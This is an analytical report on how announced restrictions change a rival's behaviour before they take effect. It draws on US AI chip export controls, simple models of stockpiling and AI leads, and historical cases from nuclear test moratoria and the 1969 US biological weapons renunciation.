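# Announcement Effects and Sequencing Risks in Unilateral AI Restrictions

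## How an announced restriction can change a rival's behaviour before it binds

In October 2023 China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, as Cao reported in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*. The United States announced new controls on such equipment that month, but they did not take effect until 17 November.

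An announcement effect is a change in behaviour that news of a restriction causes before the restriction applies. It can happen during the notice interval, which runs from the first credible signal of the restriction to the date it takes effect. The restricting state faces two risks in that interval. One is provocation, a hostile or competitive response that the rival would not have made without the restriction. The other is self-handicapping, the loss of revenue, capability or trust that the restricting state imposes on itself. A state can suffer both at once if its losses begin on the day of the announcement while its rival remains free to act.

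### Denial, self-restraint and the possible responses

Restrictions on technology come in two kinds. Denial controls, such as export controls, limit what a rival may obtain. Self-restraint limits what a state itself develops, tests or deploys, as when a nuclear power stops testing. For an AI company, a ban on selling its best model to foreign customers would be a denial control, while a ban on training its next model would be self-restraint.

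A rival that expects a restriction will often stockpile by moving purchases earlier, which is known as pull-forward buying. This can be worthwhile even when the restriction looks unlikely. If storing a year's extra supply costs a twentieth of what the buyer would lose by going without, a 5 per cent chance of being cut off is enough to justify the purchase, so even rumours can affect orders. Sellers have little reason to object. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that stockpiling reduces the harm to American sellers and their Chinese customers but makes it easier for China to become self-sufficient.

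Substitution investment is slower and lasts longer. The target pays for domestic or third-country replacements for whatever it may lose. Companies outside the target country do something similar when they "design out" American parts to escape American rules. Many firms complained about this to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls. How long a replacement takes depends heavily on the product. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share in deposition, etching and ion implantation, but that lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, remained one of their weakest areas.

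The rival can also retaliate against the restricting state or its firms. One week after Washington published new chip controls in December 2024, China announced an anti-monopoly investigation of the American chip designer Nvidia. CSIS interpreted this as retaliation. There was some support for that view, as foreign officials said in interviews that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted that earlier antitrust actions were retaliatory. If the rival retaliates before a rule takes effect, it may also be able to influence the rule while it can still change.

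Lastly, the rival can accelerate its own programme. Unlike substitution, which replaces a missing input, acceleration brings forward the capability that the two states are competing over. In practice one can lead to the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution argument that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of computing power learn to use it more efficiently.

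A rival has fewer ways to respond when a state halts its own AI work. There is usually nothing to stockpile and no lost input to replace, and the rival has little reason to retaliate. It may still accelerate its own work, or it may slow down if it was racing out of fear. The state can try to encourage a slowdown through conditional restraint, which lasts only while the rival does something specified and observable.

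### How a US export control comes into being

Most of the recent evidence on denial concerns American export controls, and a rival can learn something at several steps in their timetable. BIS works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its instruments include the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and the foreign direct product rule, which extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

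Signals come before any legal text, as officials give speeches, allies negotiate, and journalists hear about drafts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's equipment rule of October 2023, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, notes that the agency had signalled in speeches at its 2022 annual conference that it intended to pursue further controls. Talks with allies are particularly prone to leaks and hard to skip. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. Each ally then needs its own law and start date. Japan began restricting equipment exports on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 1 September. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) reports that Dutch equipment exports to China had shown no clear trend before 2023 and then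 "skyrocketed" from May, some months before Dutch licensing began.

An ordinary US regulation starts as a proposed rule, on which the public comments before the agency issues a final version. Export controls are exempt from this procedure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered any comments. It did so in 2023. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reports that BIS announced the new rules on 17 October, with effect from 17 November. The equipment rule stayed open for comment until 18 December. The law did not require the month's delay, but BIS chose it for most of the changes to gather public input.

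Other rules have come with much less official warning. The controls of December 2024 took effect immediately, although Dorsey & Whitney's *Export Controls Aimed at China* (2024) notes that exporters had until 31 December to comply with some of the changes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS released a rule on 15 November 2026 covering data centres outside China that rent out advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rule took effect four days later.

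A control can be in force for a year and still have little effect, because most of these controls require a licence rather than forbid the sale outright. Much then depends on how BIS treats applications. It may apply a presumption of denial, which means an applicant should expect refusal, or review applications case by case, which leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS moved some AI chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Writing about chipmaking tools in *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023) judged American licensing after October 2022 "surprisingly loose" and thought the damage to Chinese chipmaking was smaller than people had first expected.

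BIS also writes grace periods into its rules. The 2023 equipment rule included a temporary general licence, a standing permission that let American and allied toolmakers keep sending certain items to factories in China until the end of 2025 while they looked for other suppliers. It did not cover production directed by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 2026 rule gives data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, and gives some shipments already under way a conditional 30 days. The 2023 licence eased the cost to friendly companies and excluded Chinese toolmakers, whereas a grace period for a data centre with Chinese customers may also give those customers another three months of computing.

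The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can suspend a rule it has already published. It issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. This gives a rival unusually generous notice, with the full text of the rule and more than a year to prepare.

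### When notice begins

Buyers respond to the restrictions they expect, so measuring the notice interval from publication is misleading. By that measure, it was a month in 2023, close to zero in December 2024 and four days in 2026. The December 2024 controls covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Reuters had reported in late July that such memory was a likely target, and by early August, according to CSIS, Chinese firms were stockpiling it on a massive scale. Measured from the Reuters report, buyers had about four months' notice.

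The 2026 rule also leaked, through The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which drew on two people familiar with the process. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). The evidence is thin, since it rests on three unnamed sources who described internal discussions and approaches to data centre operators, and who linked the rush partly to a bill in Congress. Still, the approaches came before BIS released anything.

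Delivery times support the same conclusion. Chipmaking tools arrive between six months and a year after the customer orders them, according to TechNode's *China’s imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Most machines that reached China in October 2023 had therefore been ordered by the spring, so the announcement of 17 October could not have prompted those orders.

A signal counts as credible once it is strong enough for the rival to spend money in response, but the date when that happens is debatable. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named that equipment as a logical next target for restrictions. Their commentary may have been the first signal, or CXMT may simply have wanted to enter a growing market. An analyst who dates the signal too late will count early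 preparation as normal trade, and dating it too early will cause the opposite error.

### A toy example of denial

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival uses an imported good at a steady rate. A substitute takes L years to mature after the first credible signal of a restriction. The notice period lasts T years, during which the rival buys the good at k times the rate it normally uses it.

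In each year of notice the rival uses one year's supply and stores k − 1. When the control takes effect, the stockpile will last another (k − 1)T years. Add the T years of notice, and the rival runs out kT years after the signal. The substitute is ready after L years. The control leaves the rival short only between those two dates, so it binds for

L − kT years,

or never, if that number is negative.

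Suppose L = 5 and k = 3. With six months' notice, the control binds for 3.5 years. With eighteen months' notice it binds for half a year, and with twenty months or more it never binds. Each month of notice shortens the binding period by three months, one because work on the substitute starts a month earlier and two because of the extra stock. The table gives the binding period in years for other rates of buying, with L still at 5.

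| Rate of buying | No notice | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (no stockpiling) | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| k = 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| k = 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The example leaves out several factors, some of which lengthen the time a control binds and some of which shorten it. Spoilage and obsolescence both reduce the life of a stockpile. Obsolescence matters more for AI chips, because a chip can work perfectly and still be too slow to compete with. The restricting state may also be able to cut off servicing for machines. The 2023 rule, for example, kept limits on Americans servicing certain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. All of these factors make the control bind for longer than the formula gives.

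Limited supply has the same effect, because it holds k down. If delivery takes six months or more, a buyer with one month's notice can speed up existing orders but cannot get newly ordered machines in time, so k stays near 1. A buyer can rent computing power much faster. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the extreme case. One download before a restriction gives a permanent supply, which loses value only as the model becomes obsolete.

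The formula also treats L as fixed, though the stockpile may change it. CSIS argues that the foreign equipment China already has leaves fewer tools for Chinese firms to develop themselves and gives them machines to reverse-engineer, which would shorten L. But a large stockpile might also make that development less urgent, which would lengthen L.

Finally, the formula omits substitution that would have happened anyway. If the rival had started its programme two years before the signal, the substitute would be three years away instead of five. With six months' notice, the control would then bind for 1.5 years instead of the 3.5 the formula gave. None of that two-year difference would be an announcement effect.

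### A toy example of self-restraint

Suppose a state leads its rival by nine months, meaning that the rival, at its present pace, needs nine months to reach the leader's current position. Both have moved at the same pace until now. The leader then announces that it will halve its pace.

If the leader slows to half the rival's pace and the rival does not speed up, the leader's nine-month lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 months. If the announcement also makes the rival 20 per cent faster, the lead shrinks by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 months every month and lasts 9 ÷ 0.7, or about 13 months. The lead runs out in both cases because the leader chose to slow down, which is self-handicapping. When the rival speeds up in response to the announcement, which is provocation, the lead runs out about five months sooner.

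A friendlier response also has a large effect. A rival that slows to three-quarters of its old pace needs 36 months to catch up, and one that halves its pace, as the leader did, never catches up. The case for slowing down therefore depends a great deal on the rival's pace, which the leader does not control and may find hard to observe.

A nine-month lead is plausible for AI, though the evidence for it is weak. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, shows the American lead widening from between three and six months to nine. The example simply assumes the speeds, whereas formal models of racing derive them from each side's incentives. The example also ignores copying. A rival that learns mostly from the leader's published work or products will slow down when the leader does, so the lead will last longer. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a first mover in AI probably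 cannot hold its advantage for long. If so, the leader would have lost part of that lead anyway.

### What would the rival have done anyway?

Suppose the rival in the second example had already planned to go 20 per cent faster. The lead would still last 13 months after the slowdown, and an observer would see the same events, but the announcement would not have caused the acceleration. The same problem arises with any stockpile or new factory, because calling it an announcement effect implies that the rival would have acted differently without the announcement.

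Economists use comparison groups to estimate what would have happened without a restriction. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They measured how sales to China of products under American controls changed after each of four rounds of controls, and compared this with changes in sales of the same products to other countries and in sales to China of chip-related products outside the controls. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from economies other than the United States rose by about 66 per cent relative to those comparisons.

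This method is less reliable if buyers act before a control takes effect, because the "before" months then already contain part of the response. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant divergence in the months before the controls. That is reassuring but not conclusive when controls arrive in rounds, because the months before one round are also the months after another. Purchases that Chinese firms made in 2023 to get ahead of the next restriction can look like a response to the previous one. Bonnet and colleagues themselves think that fear of coming Dutch and Japanese controls accelerated the buying. Their 66 per cent figure therefore probably includes both replacement of American suppliers and stockpiling, and the trade data cannot show how much is due to each.

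An earlier study by Hayakawa, using a similar approach, found instead that the American controls of October 2022 reduced Dutch equipment exports to China and left Japanese ones roughly unchanged. The results may differ partly because his data end in September 2023. The increase in the later study became clear only after about eight months, so his sample would have caught only the beginning of it. The two studies also used different product groups and statistical methods.

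China was already building up its chip industry before the 2022 controls, so some of the equipment would have gone there whatever Washington announced. Its national chip fund had allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and launched a second phase of $28 billion, and the government aimed to supply 70 per cent of the domestic chip market from domestic production by 2025. Chinese equipment imports rose by 14 per cent over the whole of 2023, according to Semafor's *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*, far less than the jump in October alone. This is consistent with buyers moving purchases forward as well as buying more.

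Older cases and cases of self-restraint rarely offer a comparison group. To estimate what the rival would have done without the announcement, researchers have to compare the budgets, orders and test schedules it had settled before the first signal with the changes it made afterwards. These records are patchy and often secret.

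## Nuclear testing before and after the 1958 moratorium

Some records of the 1958 nuclear test moratorium are now public. American papers show which tests officials had planned before they expected a suspension and which they added afterwards. There is good data on the dates and yields of Soviet tests, but much less on what Soviet officials had planned.

Designers test a new warhead to learn whether it works and how much energy it releases, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular in much of the world, and the Soviet Union had been calling for a ban since the mid-1950s.

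### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests that day and called on the other two nuclear powers to do the same. Shortly beforehand, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told President Eisenhower that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might declare a suspension within two or three days. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that he wanted Eisenhower to pre-empt Khrushchev by promising no tests for two years after that summer's Pacific series. Defence officials and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American warheads, strongly opposed the idea. General Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought allies might conclude that the United States had become frightened. Dulles dropped the proposal.

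The timing of the halt suited the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), drawing on Russian publications, lists five explosions at that Arctic site between 23 February and 21 March, the last of them ten days before the halt. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the series had been "of unprecedented intensity". He also objected to the conditions attached to the halt. According to *END OF NUCLEAR TESTS*, a press report of the time on Papers Past, Khrushchev's message left the Soviet Union free to resume testing if the other nuclear powers refused to stop.

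The United States and Britain were almost certain to refuse to stop testing at first. The United States had long since announced its Pacific series, Operation Hardtack, which began on 28 April. The condition for the Soviet halt was therefore about to fail, and in the meantime the halt embarrassed Washington while requiring little of Moscow. It is harder to judge whether the Soviet government hurried its winter tests to beat its own deadline. It may simply have waited for a planned series to end before announcing the halt.

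### Eisenhower's offer and the American rush

That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

American officials argued through August about who would lose from a suspension. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the United States would lose militarily. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that stopping laboratory work would move the two countries towards a stalemate. Dulles agreed there were dangers but thought isolation would be worse, because governments in Japan, India and elsewhere would no longer stand with a country that insisted on testing.

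In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume. His negotiators would be ready by 31 October. An earlier draft, in Dulles's *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, had the suspension start on 1 October. Neither text explains the change, but it gave the laboratories an extra month before the suspension.

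Officials also considered how the length of the halt would look. At a White House meeting recorded in Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Christian Herter of the State Department discussed cutting it to nine months, but said the United States would then seem to be stopping only until its next series was ready in the middle of 1959. A one-year halt was open to much the same objection, because American laboratories normally spent two years preparing for a Pacific series and prepared for Nevada tests on a similar cycle in the alternate years. In a statement circulated by its UN representative, Sobolev's *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, the Soviet government called a year just long enough to analyse the last tests and prepare the next ones.

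On the day of Eisenhower's public offer, McCone privately told him what the laboratories could still fire before the end of October. They discussed it again on 27 August. Within two days McCone made a written request, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, in which he explained that his agency and the Defense Department had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension". He asked for nine nuclear detonations in Nevada. Six were already scheduled for the autumn, so the expected suspension had added three. Five of the nine were below one kiloton, and the largest was 20 kilotons. McCone also planned up to seven safety tests, which check that a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear reaction if it goes off by accident. He and Eisenhower had agreed to drop a high-yield missile warhead test in the Pacific that the Defense Department wanted. Eisenhower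 approved the rest on 29 August.

McCone had warned that the list might change, and it more than doubled. The Defense Nuclear Agency's official history, *Operation HARDTACK II*, records 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. Most of the 37 took place in October.

That is 13 more weapons tests than the six on the original schedule. The increase in safety tests cannot be measured this way because the earlier plan provided for them only "as needed". Not all 13 weapons tests were necessarily extra in the long run. The laboratories would probably have conducted some of them in 1959 if testing had continued, so in effect they were collecting test data early. The United States conducted 77 tests in all of 1958, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the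 arms race.

### The Soviet tests of autumn 1958

The Soviet Union resumed testing at Novaya Zemlya on 30 September, after a six-month pause, and by 25 October it had carried out 19 tests there, two of which failed. This was fewer than the American total, but the bombs were far bigger. The yields that Khalturin and colleagues list add up to nearly 13 megatons, and six of the explosions reached a megaton or more. The largest shot on McCone's list was a fiftieth of a megaton.

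In its October statement, the Soviet government blamed the Western powers for compelling it to resume testing. It said the United States alone had exploded some fifty devices since 31 March, sometimes two or three in a day, and claimed the right to match every American and British test since that date, one for one.

The dates only partly support this account. The American tests began on 28 April, but the Soviet Union did not start its own series until five months later, 39 days after Eisenhower named a start date for the moratorium. It had almost finished by that date. This timing looks more like a response to the deadline than to the American tests, though a large series takes time to prepare and Moscow may have begun this earlier in the summer. It may also have already planned an autumn series. It had tested at Novaya Zemlya in September and October 1957, and its navy held manoeuvres there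 every autumn.

TIME's *The Atom* reported that Dulles had a different theory. He said some Western experts believed the Geneva talks had shown Soviet scientists how far behind they were, and that Moscow had then lost interest in a suspension. The Soviet statement called this absurd and pointed out that the experts at Geneva had not discussed how advanced anyone's weapons were.

The last Soviet tests came on 1 and 3 November, after the Geneva negotiations had opened. Both were missile tests at Kapustin Yar, in the south of European Russia, according to *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a compilation by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Eisenhower had made his offer conditional on the Soviet Union not testing, so he was now entitled to withdraw it. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear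 Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, he declared the United States free of its obligation but continued the suspension "for the time being". He also said that the United States had stopped on 31 October with its own series unfinished.

The Soviet Union then stopped as well. It had carried out about 21 tests since September, fewer than half as many as the American tests it had complained about, so it left most of its claimed quota unused. The moratorium had no signed text, and it survived its first week because Eisenhower chose not to enforce his own condition over two late Soviet tests.

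### The resumption of September 1961

Neither side tested for almost three years. In the spring of 1960, the negotiators in Geneva came close to agreeing on a ban that would have left small underground explosions to a separate moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, and the summit where leaders might have settled the remaining points failed. When President Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were pressing him to resume testing, and the Soviet military was pressing Khrushchev to do the same.

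On 21 June Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them testing would resume that autumn. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) thinks the Berlin crisis was the main reason, along with Khrushchev's wish to look tough to a new president he considered weak.

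Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected at the meeting and was the only one to oppose the decision openly. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then went back to work and took charge of the largest bomb in the series.

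The Soviet government announced its decision to resume nuclear testing on 30 August, and the first explosion followed 49 hours later, according to TIME's *Russia*. Soviet scientists had known for seven weeks, while the Americans had two days' notice.

Seven weeks is a short time to organise a major test series, but some of the groundwork already existed. Khalturin and colleagues found that during the moratorium the Soviet Union had built a special area at Novaya Zemlya for explosions of around 100 megatons. The designers of the giant bomb also found a huge casing left over from a project the government had abandoned in the 1950s. This groundwork let Khrushchev act quickly once he had decided to resume testing, but it doesn't prove that he had meant to break the moratorium from the start. A government that expects to resume one day, or fears that its rival will, has good reason to keep a test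 site ready.

Counts of Soviet tests in 1961 range from 57 to 59, all in the last four months of the year. The higher figure comes from the official Russian list, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the bomb later known as the Tsar Bomba over Novaya Zemlya, with a yield of 50 megatons, though Khalturin and colleagues prefer an estimate of 58 megatons. It was designed to yield 100 megatons, but Sakharov had replaced some of its uranium with lead to reduce the fallout. The Soviet Union conducted another 79 tests in 1962. The NRDC estimates that those two years account for 77 per cent of the energy released by all Soviet tests between 1949 and 1990.

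The United States was less ready. It could begin testing underground by the middle of September, but only with small devices, and the White House worried that these would compare badly with the Soviet explosions. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, persuaded Kennedy not to try testing larger ones immediately. American atmospheric tests did not start until April 1962, more than seven months after the Soviet ones. The United States had closed its old proving ground in the Marshall Islands during the moratorium, so it held the new series at Johnston Atoll and in what is now Kiribati. Lack of preparation caused only part of the delay. Kennedy also faced strong international opposition to atmospheric testing, and would probably have hesitated even if the bombs had been ready.

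The Soviet series also had some effect on American plans. The White House publicly dismissed 100-megaton bombs as militarily pointless, but Wellerstein found that an official at the Atomic Energy Commission privately asked both weapons laboratories what it would take to build one and had rough estimates within a week. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California suggested reconsidering yields of up to 1,000 megatons. The United States never built such a weapon, and interest faded after the 1963 treaty.

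### Did the moratorium handicap the United States?

American critics of the moratorium had feared that a closed society could secretly prepare to resume testing while American laboratories declined. Even Dulles, who supported the suspension, preferred two years to three because a shorter halt would make it easier to keep laboratory staff. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the critics could cite the two days' warning, the dozens of Soviet explosions that autumn and the long wait for an American atmospheric test.

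This is good evidence that the moratorium left the United States slower to resume testing, but much weaker evidence that American weapons fell behind. Wellerstein judges that the lack of testing stifled warhead innovation on both sides, while both stockpiles kept growing. The United States had entered the moratorium after 77 tests in a single year, against 34 Soviet tests. In 1961 it still had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which had hardly any intercontinental missiles in place. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered "a relatively weak position". A testing freeze tends to suit the side with more proven designs, and the Soviet Union, the weaker side, broke this one.

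McCone had predicted the opposite, that a halt in testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. But Khalturin and colleagues describe a Soviet programme that usually matched American firsts within four years and drew much of its motivation from American successes, so without American tests it had fewer new successes to follow. McCone would have been right if Soviet designers could have caught up through laboratory work alone.

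Secret testing was the other worry. Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, warned at a meeting in August 1958 that somewhere below 25 kilotons the Soviet Union would gain more from continued testing than the United States would. Small underground tests were also the hardest to detect. At the same meeting, CIA director Allen Dulles said his agency expected that if the risk of being caught was substantial, Moscow would comply or find an excuse to denounce the agreement rather than cheat. This was fairly close to what happened. In 1961 the Soviet government justified resuming tests by saying the Americans were about to start testing underground.

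The Soviet figures also raise doubts about how much testing the moratorium prevented. The official list has 16 tests in 1957, 34 in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. The average from 1958 to 1962 was 34 a year, more than double the 1957 figure, so the Soviet Union may have shifted much of its testing to before or after the halt. But Soviet testing had been growing fast before the halt, and the total might have been higher still without it.

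The American disadvantage did not last long. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests, 17 more than the Soviet Union, although the largest Soviet explosions were much bigger. The United States had lost the initiative for some months and some of its ability to test at short notice. These losses mattered, but they do not show that it would have been better off if both countries had kept testing.

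### Kennedy's halt and the treaty of 1963

By the end of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had both finished very large series of nuclear tests. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The halt applied at once, so neither side had time to rush tests before it began. The United States also gave up little. Its laboratories had just collected the results of their atmospheric series and could continue testing underground, and the Soviet Union had not tested since December 1962.

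Khrushchev called Kennedy's June 1963 speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow that summer, and on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The halt was probably less decisive than the speed suggests. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between the leaders, and then the whole speech, with starting to improve relations. The speech also called for easing Cold War tensions and making a new effort on a test ban, so nobody can separate the effect of the halt from that of the rest. The Cuban missile crisis had already made both governments keener to agree. According to Kennedy's negotiator, Averell Harriman, Khrushchev also hoped to isolate China, which was determined to test. Sakharov had also been urging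 the Soviet leadership to accept a limited ban.

The terms were also easier to agree on, because the treaty left out underground tests. A comprehensive ban had kept failing over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory, and inspections mattered mainly for telling underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States had raised a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea outright until late spring 1963.

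The long Soviet pause began more than five months before Kennedy spoke, so it is not clear evidence of restraint in response to him either. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the pause partly to the treaty negotiations and partly to preparations for large-scale underground testing, which began in March 1964. The Soviet Union conducted 14 tests in 1965 and 31 in 1978. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, which eliminated most of the fallout, but it did not stop them from developing new warheads.

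### France and China before the comprehensive ban

In the mid-1990s, governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and France and China wanted to finish their own tests first. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, the year France suspended testing. On 13 June 1995, France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests, to start that September and end by May 1996, after which France would sign the treaty. France carried out six in the South Pacific, the last on 27 January 1996, and then stopped permanently. China had never paused its testing. It tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, and declared a moratorium the day after its final test on 29 July. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

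France faced widespread protests and consumer boycotts, but the United States, Russia and Britain did not respond with tests of their own. They had less reason to do so than Moscow had in 1958, because France was not their main rival and two of them had already tested far more than France (1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones). Chirac had also announced a maximum number of tests and an end date in advance, so other governments could tell that this was a final series rather than a return to regular testing.

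The French government said it needed the tests to confirm a new warhead's design and to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. By that account, the last series helped make a permanent ban acceptable in France. The 1958 Nevada tests may have similarly helped Eisenhower, whose defence officials had opposed a suspension and were then allowed most of the tests they called essential.

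It is uncertain how far the coming treaty accelerated either programme. France had tested six times a year in 1990 and 1991, so its final series amounted to one more year at the old rate. China had tested once in 1993 and twice in 1994, so its two tests a year in 1995 and 1996 were hardly an acceleration.

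## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Unlike the nuclear test moratorium, his decision took effect at once and set no conditions for the Soviet Union. It also gave outsiders no right to check American compliance. By about 1972 the Soviet Union, which had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, had decided to build a far larger one.

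### What the United States gave up

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and limited American research to defensive measures such as immunisation. He asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing weapons, and he supported the aims of a treaty Britain had proposed that summer.

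Nixon's confidential instructions to officials, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), were a little looser. They allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where scientists needed it to work out what defences were required. This exception was reasonable, because it is hard to design a vaccine or a detector without some idea of the weapon, but it meant that some permitted work could look to outsiders much like the work Nixon had ended.

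He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The decision followed a six-month policy review, the first in more than 15 years. In an October 1969 summary of the review, National Security Council staff wrote that the country had no coherent policy on chemical and biological weapons. They saw little military advantage in biological agents that only incapacitate people, and no basic role for them in deterrence. Keeping a full capability would also have meant expanding the programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so officials thought it could give up biological ones without much military disadvantage.

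*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, and that Nixon ended the programme just as it was coming to fruition. The review suggests that he wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons were not worth having, so that they would not acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. He was also facing heavy criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. These explanations are compatible with the policy review, since a nuclear power gains little from a second way of destroying cities and is worse off if smaller states acquire one.

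### The Soviet expansion

The date of the Soviet decision is uncertain. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony to Congress, puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and to 1972 in others. If Soviet leaders had decided early in 1969, Nixon's announcement could not have influenced them.

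The Soviet Union already had weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other natural diseases, and its scientists had improved the strains by mutation and selection. In the new "second-generation" programme, they set out to use genetic engineering, for example to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the leadership created by a top-secret order in 1971. It looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to the General Staff, the body that planned Soviet military strategy and forces.

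Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the programme, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready for wartime production and together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order.

### Why Moscow wanted a larger programme

Soviet files on the decision remain closed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many former Biopreparat scientists for a history they published in 2012, but none of the scientists had clearance to know about decisions at the top. Any account of the leadership's motives is therefore partly guesswork.

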